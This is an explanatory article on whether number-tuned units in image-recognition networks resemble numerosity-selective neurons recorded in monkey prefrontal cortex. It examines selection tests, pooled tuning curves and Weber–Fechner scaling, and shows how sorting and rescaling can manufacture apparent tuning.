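# Comparing tuning curves of artificial network units with recorded monkey prefrontal neurons: what similarity shows and what it does not

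## Number-selective neurons and artificial units: the background

Number-selective neurons are nerve cells whose firing depends on how many items an animal is looking at. Each has a preferred numerosity, or number of items, at which it fires most, and it fires less as the displayed number moves away from that. Researchers have found such neurons in cats, monkeys, humans, crows and chickens, as Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues note in *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (2025). Much of the work in monkeys has centred on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and the ventral intraparietal area (VIP), at the bottom of a fold in the parietal lobe. Prefrontal neurons also respond to much besides number, including colours, remembered locations and whether two stimuli match.

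Artificial neural networks, the computer models behind most image recognition, consist of simple elements called units that each compute one number from their inputs. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported that some units in a network trained only to name objects in photographs each respond most to a particular number of dots, with response curves much like those of prefrontal neurons. How much this similarity shows depends partly on how experimenters obtain the curves from monkeys and from the network.

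### What a tuning curve is

Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, define a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. Here the property is numerosity. To measure a tuning curve, the experimenter lowers a fine metal electrode into the cortex of an awake monkey, where it picks up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of single neurons near its tip. The monkey is shown a display of, say, six dots, and the experimenter counts a neuron's spikes over a fixed period. The experimenter presents different numbers of dots in random order, repeating each number many times.

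Suppose a neuron fired 9, 14, 8 and 13 spikes on four trials with six dots. The average, 11, is one point on its tuning curve. If four dots gave an average of 7, eight dots gave 8, and no other number gave more than 11, the neuron's preferred numerosity is six. The curve shows these averages but not the spread around them, such as the difference between the trials with 8 and 14 spikes. The test for whether a neuron is number-selective does take that spread into account.

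### The prefrontal recordings

The monkey data in the network comparison come from two adult male rhesus monkeys studied by Nieder and Merten (2007) in *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities*. Earlier experiments of this kind had covered only the numbers one to five, which made it hard to tell a neuron that peaks at five from one that fires more the more dots there are. Nieder and Merten tested sixteen numerosities, 1 and every even number from 2 to 30.

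In the matching task, a monkey grasped a lever and kept its gaze on a central point. A sample display of dots appeared for half a second, followed by a one-second delay and then a test display. If the test display had the same number of dots as the sample, the monkey had to release the lever to earn juice. Otherwise it had to hold on until a second test display, which always matched. The wrong numbers were about 30 or 60 percent above or below the right one, so a sample of ten dots might be followed by a test display of 4, 7, 13 or 16.

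Displays with more dots usually also have more black ink and a denser pattern, so a neuron sensitive to either could be mistaken for one tuned to number. The experimenters therefore used several stimulus sets. In the standard set, the dots varied at random in size and position. In one control set, all the displays in a trial had the same total dot area, and in the other they had the same average density. The experimenters used new images for every session, and the sample and test displays in a trial were never identical.

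Nieder and Merten recorded 519 neurons, taking those the electrodes encountered without searching for responsive ones, so the percentages below are meaningful estimates for the region. They counted spikes over 500 milliseconds for the sample period, shifted by each neuron's response latency, and over 800 milliseconds for the memory delay.

### Which neurons count as selective

A curve drawn through sixteen averages will have a highest point even if the neuron's firing does not depend on number, because chance makes some averages larger than others. To distinguish real selectivity from chance, researchers use a two-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA. "Two-way" means that the analysis considers two factors that might explain the spike counts, the numerosity of the display and the stimulus set it came from. Each combination of the two, such as ten dots from the standard set, is called a cell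 and contains the counts from several trials.

The analysis tests whether the average counts differ between numerosities regardless of stimulus set, whether they differ between stimulus sets regardless of number, and whether the effect of number changes from one set to the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Three invented neurons, each with only two numerosities, show each of these effects in isolation.

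| Invented neuron | 4 dots, standard | 4 dots, control | 16 dots, standard | 16 dots, control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 spikes | 12 | 5 | 5 | numerosity only |
| B | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 | stimulus set only |
| C | 12 | 5 | 5 | 12 | interaction only |

For each question, the analysis compares the differences between averages with the spread of the counts within cells. A gap of seven spikes is convincing if repeated trials in a cell differ by one or two spikes, but much less so if they differ by ten. The result is a p value, the probability of finding differences at least this large if the factor had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the neuron is unselective.

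Viswanathan and Nieder (2013), in *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"*, checked how often their analysis would pass the p < 0.01 threshold by chance. They randomly assigned spike counts from real neurons to the numerosity labels, which destroys any true relation to number, and ran the analysis on the shuffled data 506,000 times. The p value was under 0.01 in 5,306 of these tests, or about 1 percent, as expected by chance.

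Nieder and Merten called a neuron numerosity-selective if its activity showed a significant effect of numerosity (p below 0.01) but no significant effect of stimulus set and no significant interaction between the two. Of the invented neurons, only A would pass. In the sample period, 150 of the 519 real neurons (29 percent) passed, and these are the 150 compared with the network. In the memory delay, 138 (27 percent) passed. About five would be expected to pass by chance.

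The rule's first condition requires evidence of an effect, but the other two are met when evidence is lacking. A neuron with a weak sensitivity to dot area can therefore pass because the trials were too few or too noisy to reveal it. A looser threshold admits more neurons on number but also excludes more on stimulus set. Diester and Nieder (2007), in *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, used a threshold of 0.05 with the numbers one to four. They classed 229 of 692 prefrontal neurons (33 percent) as selective for the number of dots during the sample, not far from the figure in the larger range. Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026), in *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, still used a version of this test, applying a two-factor ANOVA with a threshold of 0.01 to 247 VIP neurons, with number and format (dots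 or numerals) as the factors.

### From single neurons to pooled curves

Neurons differ greatly in how fast they fire, so Nieder and Merten rescaled each selective neuron's tuning curve before averaging the curves. They set the neuron's highest average firing rate for any numerosity to 100 percent and its lowest to 0, with the rest in between. They then averaged the rescaled curves of all neurons with the same preferred numerosity, which gave one pooled tuning curve for each preferred numerosity, from 1 up to 30.

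These results depend on assigning each neuron to the right group. To check the assignments, the experimenters randomly split each neuron's trials into halves, found the preferred numerosity in each half, and correlated the two across neurons. They repeated this a hundred times. The average correlation was 0.80 for the sample period and 0.76 for the delay, so the preferences were reproducible, though not perfectly. The check doesn't test whether the neurons were number-selective, because it included only neurons that had already passed the ANOVA.

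The neurons' preferred numerosities covered the whole range, but unevenly. The most common was 1, and the proportion of neurons fell as numerosity increased, except for a slight rise at 26, 28 and 30 in the sample period. Some neurons assigned to 30 may have peaked beyond the tested range.

The activity of these neurons also correlated with the monkeys' performance. When a monkey made a mistake, the response to the preferred numerosity fell to 71.4 percent of its level on correct trials during the sample and to 69.5 percent during the delay. A lapse of attention could lower both the firing and the performance, but the correlation still links the neurons to behavior, which a tuning curve alone cannot do.

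### The Weber–Fechner law and the width of the curves

The pooled curves get wider as the preferred numerosity grows, in a way that resembles an old finding about the senses. By Weber's law, the smallest change in a stimulus that an observer can notice is a constant fraction of the stimulus. Suppose a monkey can just tell 13 dots from 10. The difference is 3, or 30 percent. To notice a change from 20 dots the monkey would then need 26, and from 30 dots it would need 39. Gustav Fechner, in the nineteenth century, drew from this that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus:

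S = k · log(I)

where I is the size of the stimulus, S the strength of the sensation and k a constant. On a logarithmic axis equal ratios have equal lengths, so the step from 10 to 13 is exactly as long as the step from 20 to 26.

Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, asked whether neurons follow the same rule. Tuning curves that widen for larger numbers are consistent with two schemes. The brain might represent number on a linear scale with imprecision that grows with the number, or on a compressed scale with constant imprecision. Both schemes make 8 and 9 harder to tell apart than 2 and 3, but they predict differently shaped curves. The curves are symmetric on a linear axis under the first scheme and on a logarithmic axis under the second. When plotted on a linear axis, the second scheme's curves fall more gradually on the side of the larger numbers.

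To decide between them, Nieder and Miller recorded 352 prefrontal neurons while two monkeys matched displays of one to five items. Of these neurons, 131 had significant tuning during the sample. The experimenters plotted the pooled curves on four axes of increasing compression (linear, square root, roughly cube root, and logarithmic) and fitted a Gaussian, a symmetric bell curve, to each. A better fit meant a more symmetric curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the sample-period curves scored 0.72, 0.83, 0.86, and 0.89 on the four axes, in that order. The fitted Gaussians widened with preferred numerosity on the linear axis but stayed nearly constant in width on the logarithmic axis.

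Nieder and Miller called the differences in fit small but consistent. They are small because a bell curve drawn on the wrong axis is only slightly skewed and still fits fairly well. Five numerosities also give few points for fitting a curve, and the curves for one and five are cut off at the ends of the range.

The recordings with numerosities up to 30 strengthen this result. On a linear axis, the standard deviation of the fitted Gaussian in Nieder and Merten's data grew by about 0.38 items for every extra item in the preferred numerosity, so it was nearly four items larger for a curve peaking at 20 than for one peaking at 10. The slope was within 0.01 of zero on the logarithmic axis and just as flat on the cube-root axis, and the quality of fit did not differ significantly between the three compressed axes. The data therefore support a compressed scale but do not show that it is exactly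 logarithmic. When later authors describe tuning as logarithmic, the evidence usually supports only this weaker claim.

The monkeys' choices had the same form but were more precise. Nieder and Merten computed a Weber fraction, the relative width that is constant under Weber's law, for behaviour and for the pooled neural curves. It averaged 0.42 for behaviour and 1.20 for the neural curves. These values are compatible because an animal can do better than its average neuron, for instance by relying on its most sensitive ones. A pooled curve is therefore a poor guide to how finely the whole brain can tell numbers apart.

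### Monkeys that had never learned number

Training can change what neurons respond to, so the number tuning in Nieder and Merten's monkeys may have come from their long practice at judging number. Viswanathan and Nieder therefore recorded from two monkeys that had never learned to judge number. These monkeys matched displays by the colour of the dots, with 99 and 98 percent accuracy, while the number of dots varied from one to five.

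Numerosity had a significant effect on 13 percent of 238 neurons in VIP and 14 percent of 268 neurons in prefrontal cortex. When Viswanathan and Nieder also required that the stimulus set make no difference, 10 percent remained in each area (24 and 28 neurons), about ten times the rate in the scrambled data. The signal appeared a median of 71 milliseconds after display onset in VIP and 124 milliseconds in prefrontal cortex, which suggests that prefrontal neurons receive number information from the parietal lobe.

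The monkeys could in principle have solved the colour task by number, which could have undermined the result, because displays that matched in colour also matched in number and displays that differed in colour also differed in number. After the recordings, the experimenters tested for this using only black dots. The monkeys scored 43.8 and 58.8 percent, neither significantly different from the 50 percent expected by chance. The test took up only part of two sessions, so it cannot rule out a weak ability in the second monkey, but it makes a trained skill unlikely.

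Training seems to increase the proportion of number-selective neurons in prefrontal cortex. Viswanathan and Nieder found that about 30 percent of neurons there were selective in trained monkeys, twice the proportion in untrained ones, whereas in VIP the proportions were about equal. A network that has learned only to name objects is more like the untrained monkeys, but the 150 neurons in the comparison come from trained ones.

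### Convolutional networks and their units

The networks in this field are mostly convolutional networks, whose design is inspired by the visual system. Their units are arranged in layers, with the first layer processing the pixels of the image and each later layer processing the outputs of the one before. In the simplest kind of network, every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, according to the 2023 review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, units instead have local connections and share their weights, the numbers by which a unit multiplies its inputs.

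A filter is a small grid of such weights, perhaps five by five. At each position in the image, the computer multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. The networks discussed here then replace any negative sum with zero. For example, a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, might cover a bright pixel of value 0.9 and a dark neighbour of 0.2. The sum is 0.7. If the two pixels are swapped, the sum is −0.7 and the output is zero. This filter therefore responds only to edges that run from bright to dark.

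Applying one filter at every position produces a grid of outputs, called a feature map, which shows where in the image the feature occurs. Each entry in the grid is a unit. All the units in a feature map respond to the same feature in different places, and a layer has many feature maps, one for each filter. Between some layers, pooling steps keep only the largest output in each small patch, which shrinks the maps and makes each later unit depend on a larger part of the image. The last feature layer in the network of Nasr and colleagues has 768 maps of 7 by 7 units, or 37,632 units, and any part of the image can affect each of them.

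The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors, here in naming the objects in photographs. After training, the weights stay fixed. An experimenter can then show the network displays of dots, record each unit's output where a physiologist would record a spike count, and average that unit's outputs for each numerosity to get its tuning curve.

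### Trial noise and image variability

The two kinds of curve look alike when plotted, but the spread around their averages has different causes. A cortical neuron will usually give two different spike counts when a monkey sees the same picture twice. Qi and Constantinidis (2012), in *Variability of Prefrontal Neuronal Discharges before and after Training*, measured this trial noise in the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys that viewed white squares at fixed locations. They used the Fano factor, the variance of a neuron's response divided by its mean. Among neurons that responded to the squares, it averaged 1.42 before the monkeys learned a memory task and 1.31 afterwards. For a neuron with a mean of ten spikes, a Fano factor of 1.42 implies a standard deviation of nearly four spikes.

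A convolutional network with fixed weights has no such noise, so every unit responds identically each time the same image is shown. Researchers who want noise must add it. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), for example, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues added random values to the outputs of one layer. Recurrent networks, whose activity unfolds over time, can also be more consistent than the brain. In *Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks*, the activity of units in a trained network varied far less from trial to trial than that of prefrontal neurons.

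The images shown to a network do vary. Ten dots can be arranged in many ways, and a unit sensitive to a dot in the upper left corner will respond to some arrangements and not to others. Image differences affect neurons too. Nieder and Miller used 100 different images per numerosity in each session, so each image appeared only a few times, and the spread in their spike counts mixes trial noise with the effects of layout and dot size. Butts and Goldman count both as neuronal variability, since their definition includes aspects of the stimulus that the tuning curve leaves out.

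The ANOVA treats all of this variation as spread within each condition and compares the differences between numerosities against it. For a neuron, more trials help to average out the noise even if the images stay the same. For a unit, repeating an image adds no information because the response is identical each time. If every condition contained only copies of a single image, the spread within conditions would be zero, and the test would have nothing to compare the differences between numerosities against. Only new images can show whether a unit's highest average reflects the number of dots or the particular pictures used.

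## The 2019 study that matched network units to prefrontal neurons

Nasr and colleagues wanted to explain why newborn infants and untrained animals can judge number. Earlier network models did not explain this, because their designers had either built in number detectors by hand or trained the network on dot patterns. Nasr and colleagues instead trained a network on a task unrelated to number, then searched it for number-selective units using the same test and sixteen numerosities as in the monkey recordings.

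### The network and its training

The network has two parts. The first extracts features by passing a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels through eight convolutional layers and five pooling layers. The second classifies the photograph by averaging each final feature map to one number and using these averages to assign a probability to each of 1,000 object names. The designers also imitated inhibition between neighbouring neurons by dividing each unit's output by a quantity that grows with the activity of units at the same position in adjacent feature maps.

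The training photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection of pictures, each labeled with the name of its most prominent object. The network went through about 1.2 million of them ten times. It then named the object correctly in 49.9 percent of 50,000 new photographs, compared with the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. The researchers then fixed the weights, removed the classification part and recorded the outputs of the 37,632 units in the last feature layer.

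### The 336 dot images

The dot images came in three stimulus sets. In the standard set, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels. In the first control set, the dots in each image covered 1,200 pixels in total and lay 90 to 100 pixels apart on average. The second control set mixed circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles, and the convex hull of each image's items (the outline of a rubber band stretched around them) was a pentagon of constant circumference.

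Combining the sets exposes units that respond to something other than number. One standard dot covers about 150 pixels and thirty cover about 4,600, so a unit sensitive to total dot area seems to respond to number in the standard set. In the first control set, the area is constant and the unit's curve is flat, a difference the ANOVA detects as an interaction. A unit sensitive to dot size has a flat curve in the standard set, but its response varies with number in the first control set because the radius shrinks from nearly 20 pixels for a single dot to under 4 pixels for thirty. The controls are weaker for small numbers because a single dot has no distance to other dots and the pentagon applied only to images with more than four items.

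Nasr and colleagues generated seven images for each combination of numerosity and stimulus set, or 21 per numerosity and 336 in total. They chose these sample sizes to match the monkey experiments.

### How many units passed the test

Nasr and colleagues selected units by the rule that Nieder and Merten had used for neurons. A unit had to show a significant effect of numerosity, again with p below 0.01, but no significant effect of stimulus set and no significant interaction between the two. The 2019 paper gives no cutoff for the last two tests. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, assumed it was also 0.01.

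Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6 percent) passed. If no unit depended on number, about 376 would still show a significant effect of numerosity by chance, provided that the outputs satisfy the assumptions of the ANOVA. The number that passed is nearly ten times that, but it also depends on how many images are used. Zhang and Wu found that it falls steeply with more than seven images per cell.

The authors compared the network's 9.6 percent of selective units with the roughly 10 percent of selective neurons in untrained monkeys. But the neural tuning curves come from trained monkeys, in which 29 percent of neurons were selective. The network therefore resembles untrained monkeys in its proportion of selective units and, according to the authors, trained monkeys in its tuning.

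### The claimed resemblances

Nasr and colleagues first compared the individual tuning curves of six network units, with preferred numerosities of 1, 2, 4, 8, 20 and 30, and six prefrontal neurons with the same preferences. In both groups, the response declines with distance from the preferred numerosity. The researchers called the network's tuning pattern "virtually identical to those of real neurons", but they judged this by eye from these twelve curves. With 3,601 network units to choose from, it would be easy to find a similar-looking curve for almost any neuron.

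The distribution of preferred numerosities also follows the same general pattern in the network units and the 150 neurons. In the network, 1,110 units preferred 1, 826 preferred 2, 494 preferred 4 and 374 preferred 6. Together these make up 78 percent of the selective units. The counts then fall to a minimum of 19 units at 22 and rise to 133 at 30.

The study also made this comparison by eye, although standard tests for comparing two distributions exist. Such a test could have detected only fairly large differences, because 150 neurons spread over sixteen numerosities is fewer than ten per numerosity on average. If 5 percent of all selective prefrontal neurons preferred a given number, a sample of 150 would contain seven or eight of them, give or take about three. The ends of the distribution are also hard to interpret, because a unit whose response only falls or only rises with number gets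 a preferred numerosity of 1 or 30, respectively.

The other resemblances are between pooled curves. The researchers averaged the responses of all units with the same preferred numerosity and rescaled each average to run from 0 to 1, whereas Nieder and Merten had rescaled each neuron's curve before averaging. On a linear axis, the sixteen pooled curves drop more steeply towards smaller numbers than towards larger ones, as the neural curves do.

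Nasr and colleagues tested this asymmetry by fitting a Gaussian to each pooled curve on the four axes used in the monkey studies and comparing the fits. The Gaussian fitted significantly better on all three compressed axes than on the linear one (p = 0.003 for the square root, 0.001 for the cube root and 0.009 for the logarithm). The three compressed axes did not differ significantly from one another, so the network data, like the neuronal data, do not show that the logarithm fits better than the other two.

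The choice of numerosities may be one reason. The step from one item to two takes up 3 percent of a linear axis running from 1 to 30, 9 percent of a square-root axis, 12 percent of a cube-root axis and 20 percent of a logarithmic one. The compressed axes therefore differ most among the smallest numbers, and only three of the sixteen numerosities lie below six. The authors describe the scale as "possibly logarithmic" in their results, but in their discussion they write that the units "were best described on a logarithmically compressed number line", which goes beyond what their tests support.

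The last resemblance is in the width of the curves. On the linear axis, the standard deviation of the fitted Gaussian rose with preferred numerosity, with a correlation of 0.96 (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁹). On the logarithmic axis, the correlation was 0.20 and not significant (p = 0.47). The logarithmic result is consistent with constant width but does not establish it, because with only sixteen curves it is also compatible with true correlations from about −0.3 to 0.6.

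Averaging many units may also have made the trend on the linear axis look more regular than it is in single units. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) later fitted Gaussians to individual units, using displays of zero to four dots, and found a correlation of 0.56. The two values are not strictly comparable because the studies used different ranges of numbers.

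### No measure of the distance between the curves

All the significance tests in the 2019 study compare network data with other network data, either one axis with another or narrow curves with wide ones. Nieder and Merten had already run similar tests on the neurons and reached the same conclusions. Each effect therefore has the same direction in the network and the neurons. Nasr and colleagues did not calculate how far the network's curves lie from the neural ones, and most of the statistics in the two papers cannot be compared.

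| Quantity | Network units | Prefrontal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cells that are selective | 9.6% | 29% |
| Correlation of width with preferred numerosity, linear axis | 0.96 | not reported |
| Increase in width per extra item, linear axis | not reported | 0.383 |
| Average Weber fraction of the pooled curves | not reported | 1.20 |
| Agreement of preferred numerosity between halves of the data | not reported | 0.80 |
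| Response to preferred numerosity on error trials, relative to correct trials | 91% | 71.4% |

The correlation between preferred number and tuning width measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and the slope measures how steep that line is. Suppose the curves that peak at 10, 20 and 30 have widths of 4, 8 and 12 items in one system and 1, 2 and 3 in another. The correlation is 1 in both systems, but the first system's curves are four times as wide. A correlation of 0.96 therefore does not show whether the network's curves are as wide as the monkeys'.

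A simple, direct measure would have been the root-mean-square difference between the two pooled curves across the sixteen numerosities, computed for each preferred numerosity. A result of 0.2 would mean that the curves typically differ by a fifth of their height. To judge whether that is large, one could split the neurons at random into two groups and compare their curves in the same way. "Virtually identical" could then mean that the network's curves differ from the neurons' by no more than the two groups' curves differ from each other. With so few neurons per curve, this standard would be loose, but still better than visual inspection.

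### The conclusion about the origin of the number sense

Nasr and colleagues concluded that their findings "explain the spontaneous emergence of the number sense". They based this on the tuning curves and on a matching task, in which a small added network used the selective units' responses to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. They argue that a visual system acquires number detectors as a by-product of seeing natural images, without training on number and perhaps without a specialised brain area, though they allow that later experience improves numerical ability. Nieder made a claim at least as strong in the University of Tübingen's press release *"Number sense" arises from the recognition of visible objects* (2019), saying that the network "had spontaneously developed a sense of numbers" and that this made it possible to explain the number sense of newborns and wild animals.

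If a network trained only to recognise objects develops number-selective units, such training can be enough to produce them in a network of this kind. This does not show that brains acquire their number neurons in the same way. Newborns are a difficult case for an explanation based on visual experience, because they have seen very little, while the network had processed correctly labelled photographs about 12 million times.

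Network units can pass the test for number selectivity without any visual experience. This makes newborns' number sense easier to explain, but it also means that learning to recognize objects explains less of the selectivity. Nasr and Nieder used 40 images per cell and found that 10.47 percent of units were selective in the trained network and 16.91 percent in the same network before training. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, applied the selection rule to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found 5.7 percent after training on photographs and 7.7 percent before. Training does seem to make the selective units' tuning clearer. In AlexNet, an index of how sharply they were tuned rose from 0.569 to 0.948, and Nasr and Nieder found that the units' average responses varied much less after training.

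Other researchers disagreed from the start about what the 2019 result meant. In Scientific American's *An AI System Spontaneously Develops Baby-Like Ability to Gauge Big and Small*, Véronique Izard, who studies mathematical thinking, took it to suggest that the number sense arose as a by-product of learning to recognise objects and that evolution did not select for it in its own right. Peter Gordon of Columbia University objected that such networks rely on low-level information such as lines, angles and shading, and are "not really picking up number". The control sets rule out the simplest version of this objection, that a unit responds to total dot area or dot size alone, but not the possibility that it responds to a combination of low-level features that happens to vary with number across all three sets.

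### The same procedure applied to ordinal position

Hofstetter, Daghlian and Dumoulin (2026), in *Neural Tuning for Ordinal Processing*, used the same procedure to look for units tuned to ordinal position, such as first, second or third in a row. They compared these units with brain scans of ten people.

Participants watched a "snake" of 30 segments whose colours showed which end was the start. A marker stepped from the first position to the seventh and back, with rests at the fifteenth as a baseline. Meanwhile, the researchers used functional MRI to track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. For each small patch of cortex, they found the bell curve on a logarithmic axis that best predicted the signal, which gave the patch a preferred position and a tuning width. They then checked whether a curve fitted to snakes with one segment shape also predicted the response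 to snakes with another.

It did so in eight of the ten participants, in the parietal lobe and in the premotor cortex, a frontal area involved in planning movements. In these regions the model accounted for an average of 53 percent of the variation in the signal. The bell shape was an assumption of the model, and each patch contains many neurons, so the scans do not show the curves of single cells.

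The network had the same arrangement of convolutional layers as the 2019 network and named 55.23 percent of new photographs correctly. Its test images showed snakes made of ten white segments, one of which had a red marker. The two ends of a snake looked the same, so the researchers counted the marker's position from the nearer end, which gave positions one to five. They used two sets of images, one of straight snakes and one of irregular snakes, with 80 images for each position in each set and 800 in total.

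Hofstetter and colleagues used a looser threshold, p below 0.05, and 345 of the 37,632 units (0.9 percent) passed. If neither position nor stimulus set affected any unit, about 1,700 would pass by chance. The chance figure is probably lower, because many units are likely to respond differently to straight and irregular snakes and so fail the test. Even so, the count alone does not show that more units were selective than expected by chance.

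Tests with new images provide better evidence, because peaks that arose by chance should mostly disappear on them. The 345 units showed similar tuning for the first five positions when the snakes had 16 or 20 segments, and also when the segments varied in length, which separates position from distance along the snake. However, this evidence is better only if the researchers kept each unit's original preferred position when they drew the new curves, and their description doesn't make clear whether they did.

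Half of the units (175) preferred the first position and a third (113) preferred the fifth. Only 42, 11 and 4 units preferred the second, third and fourth, so the pooled curve for the fourth position averages just four units. The human data also lean towards early positions but have no second peak at the end of the range. The network's preference for the first position might have a simple visual cause, since a marker at the end of a snake has a neighbour on only one side.

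Tuning width increased with preferred position in both the brain and the network. The correlation was 0.28 in the parietal cortex and 0.06 in the premotor cortex. In the network, a related measure was 0.37 (p = 0.03) across fifteen curves, one for each of five positions at three snake lengths. These curves are not independent because they all come from the same 345 units, so the trend is less certain than the p value indicates.

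Hofstetter and colleagues argue that finding such units after training on objects strongly suggests that ordinal tuning is a fundamental property and not just a product of the scanner task. But the units provided little usable information about position. A classifier trained on their responses to tell the first position from the others averaged 54 percent accuracy on a new set of snakes.

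## How pooling and normalising shape a curve

A pooled tuning curve may peak at six because its units respond most to six items, or only because a researcher sorted the units by their highest average response before pooling them. To tell which, one has to know which features of a pooled curve would appear in any data treated the same way.

### The procedure in formulas

Nasr and colleagues took the units that had passed the ANOVA and averaged each one's responses to the 21 images of each numerosity n:

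mᵢ(n) = average response of unit i to the images with n items

The preferred numerosity pᵢ is the n for which mᵢ(n) is highest. They then averaged the curves of all the units that share a preferred numerosity p. If there are Nₚ such units, the pooled curve is

Mₚ(n) = (1/Nₚ) · Σ mᵢ(n)

where the sum runs over those units. Finally they applied min–max normalisation, which rescales the curve to run from 0 to 1:

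Cₚ(n) = (Mₚ(n) − min Mₚ) / (max Mₚ − min Mₚ)

Every curve in the group is highest at the preferred numerosity p, so their average must be too. Rescaling then sets this peak to 1 and the lowest point to 0, however small the difference between them. A curve labelled "preferred numerosity 22" will therefore reach 1 at 22 and 0 somewhere else even if the units do not respond to number at all. Only the way the curve falls from its peak can vary with the data.

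Later network studies used the same steps. Nasr and Nieder pooled and rescaled in the same order for displays of zero to four dots. *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (2024) groups units by their largest mean response, averages each group and fits Gaussians to the results.

### Sorting pure noise

Suppose a unit's response does not depend on number. Its sixteen averages will still differ, because each comes from different images. Let the standard error of each average, the typical size of these chance deviations, be 1. If the averages are independent and normally distributed, the highest will lie 1.77 above the true mean on average. The sixteen deviations have an expected sum of zero, so the other fifteen will lie an average of 1.77/15, or about 0.12, below the true mean.

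Pooling many such units that happen to have their highest average at ten items gives a curve that is 1.77 at ten and −0.12 at every other numerosity. After rescaling, the curve has a sharp peak of 1 at ten and is close to 0 everywhere else.

Only about 1 percent of such units would pass the ANOVA, but those that did would give the same shape. The ANOVA treats the numerosities as unordered labels. When a noise unit peaks at 10, its averages for 8 and 12 are no more likely to be high than its average for 30.

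Independent noise therefore produces a peak without slopes, and the peak would be equally wide at every preferred numerosity. The published curves fall off gradually, and their fitted widths grow with the preferred numerosity. For this to happen, a unit must respond similarly to neighbouring numerosities, so its response must depend on number or on some visual property that changes with number. The slopes are evidence of that dependence, but they do not show whether any single unit has a peak in the middle of the range.

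### A falling response that looks tuned

Suppose a large group of units all have the same true response, which falls gently from 20 for one item to 12 for sixteen items, so the true preferred number of every unit is one. The measured averages contain some error because the experimenter used few images. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each average is either 5 too high or 5 too low, with equal probability.

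If a unit's average comes out low for one item, at 15, and high for two items, at 23, the unit will count as preferring two. The table gives the pooled curves this sorting produces, with the rescaled values in brackets.

| Pooled curve | 1 item | 2 items | 4 items | 8 items | 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True response of every unit | 20 (1) | 18 (0.75) | 16 (0.50) | 14 (0.25) | 12 (0) |
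| Units assigned to 2 | 15 (0.27) | 23 (1) | 16 (0.36) | 14 (0.18) | 12 (0) |
| Units assigned to 4 | 15 (0.33) | 13 (0.11) | 21 (1) | 14 (0.22) | 12 (0) |

Both sorted curves peak at an intermediate number and decline gradually towards larger ones. The decline is the real trend in the responses, but the peak is error that the sorting has collected at one number. The procedure also produces a plausible distribution of preferences, with 53 percent of the units assigned to 1, 25 percent to 2, 12.5 percent to 4, 6 percent to 8 and 3 percent to 16. The published distributions for neurons and network units are also highest at 1 and fall as the number increases.

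In the example's curve for 4, the response to one item is higher than the response to two, although one is farther from the peak. This sign of a false peak always appears when a falling response is combined with independent errors of equal size, because the true response still falls as the number of items increases to the left of the false peak. A curve that peaks at 16 and falls steadily on both sides therefore cannot come from this mechanism alone. The mechanism better explains curves that peak near the end of the range, where one side has few points or none. Most of the selective units in the 2019 network preferred six items or fewer.

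Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, used the same mechanism to challenge the recordings from monkeys that had never learned number. They proposed that Viswanathan and Nieder had recorded neurons whose firing only rises or only falls with number, known as summation coding, and that noise and sorting had made these neurons look tuned. They simulated 100 neurons each for prefrontal cortex and VIP. Half followed a rising curve, 9.01 · log(n) + 40.20, and half a falling one, −5.34 · log(n) + 54.6. Both curves came from an earlier fit to monotonic responses recorded in another parietal area. They then added normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 2 for prefrontal cortex and 4 for VIP.

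Sorting the simulated neurons by which number from one to five drew their highest response produced peaked pooled curves like those from the monkeys. The simulation also reproduced a detail of the VIP data, in which more neurons preferred four than three and more preferred three than two. This happens because the logarithm flattens as numbers increase. Assuming natural logarithms, a rising neuron's true response differs by only 2.0 between four items and five, while a falling neuron's differs by 3.7 between one item and two. With the VIP noise, the rising neuron will respond more to four than to five in 36 percent of cases, and the falling neuron more to two than to one in 26 percent, so rising neurons sorted into the wrong group are concentrated just below the top of the range.

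*Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* later cited this simulation among the evidence that summation coding is the more general mechanism. But the argument depends on how much noise remains in a neuron's average, and Chen and Verguts chose their noise levels to suit the data. Viswanathan and Nieder used only neurons with at least 30 presentations of each numerosity. A neuron firing at 50 spikes per second produces 40 spikes in the 800-millisecond window. With the Fano factor of 1.42 measured in untrained prefrontal cortex, the standard deviation would be about 9.4 spikes per second on a single trial and 1.7 for an average of 30 trials. If the simulated values are spikes per second, the simulation's prefrontal noise level is realistic, but its VIP level is more than twice this estimate. At the lower level, the two error rates drop from 36 and 26 percent to 24 and 10 percent. Some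 monotonic neurons would still be misclassified, but fewer than the VIP simulation implies.

Viswanathan and Nieder anticipated this question. They left out the neurons preferring one and five and found that the remaining VIP neurons fired less two steps from their preferred number than one step away. But if steps up and down are combined, a neuron whose firing rises with number can pass this test when wrongly assigned to four. The numbers one step away are three and five, which both excite it strongly, while the only number two steps away is two, which excites it less.

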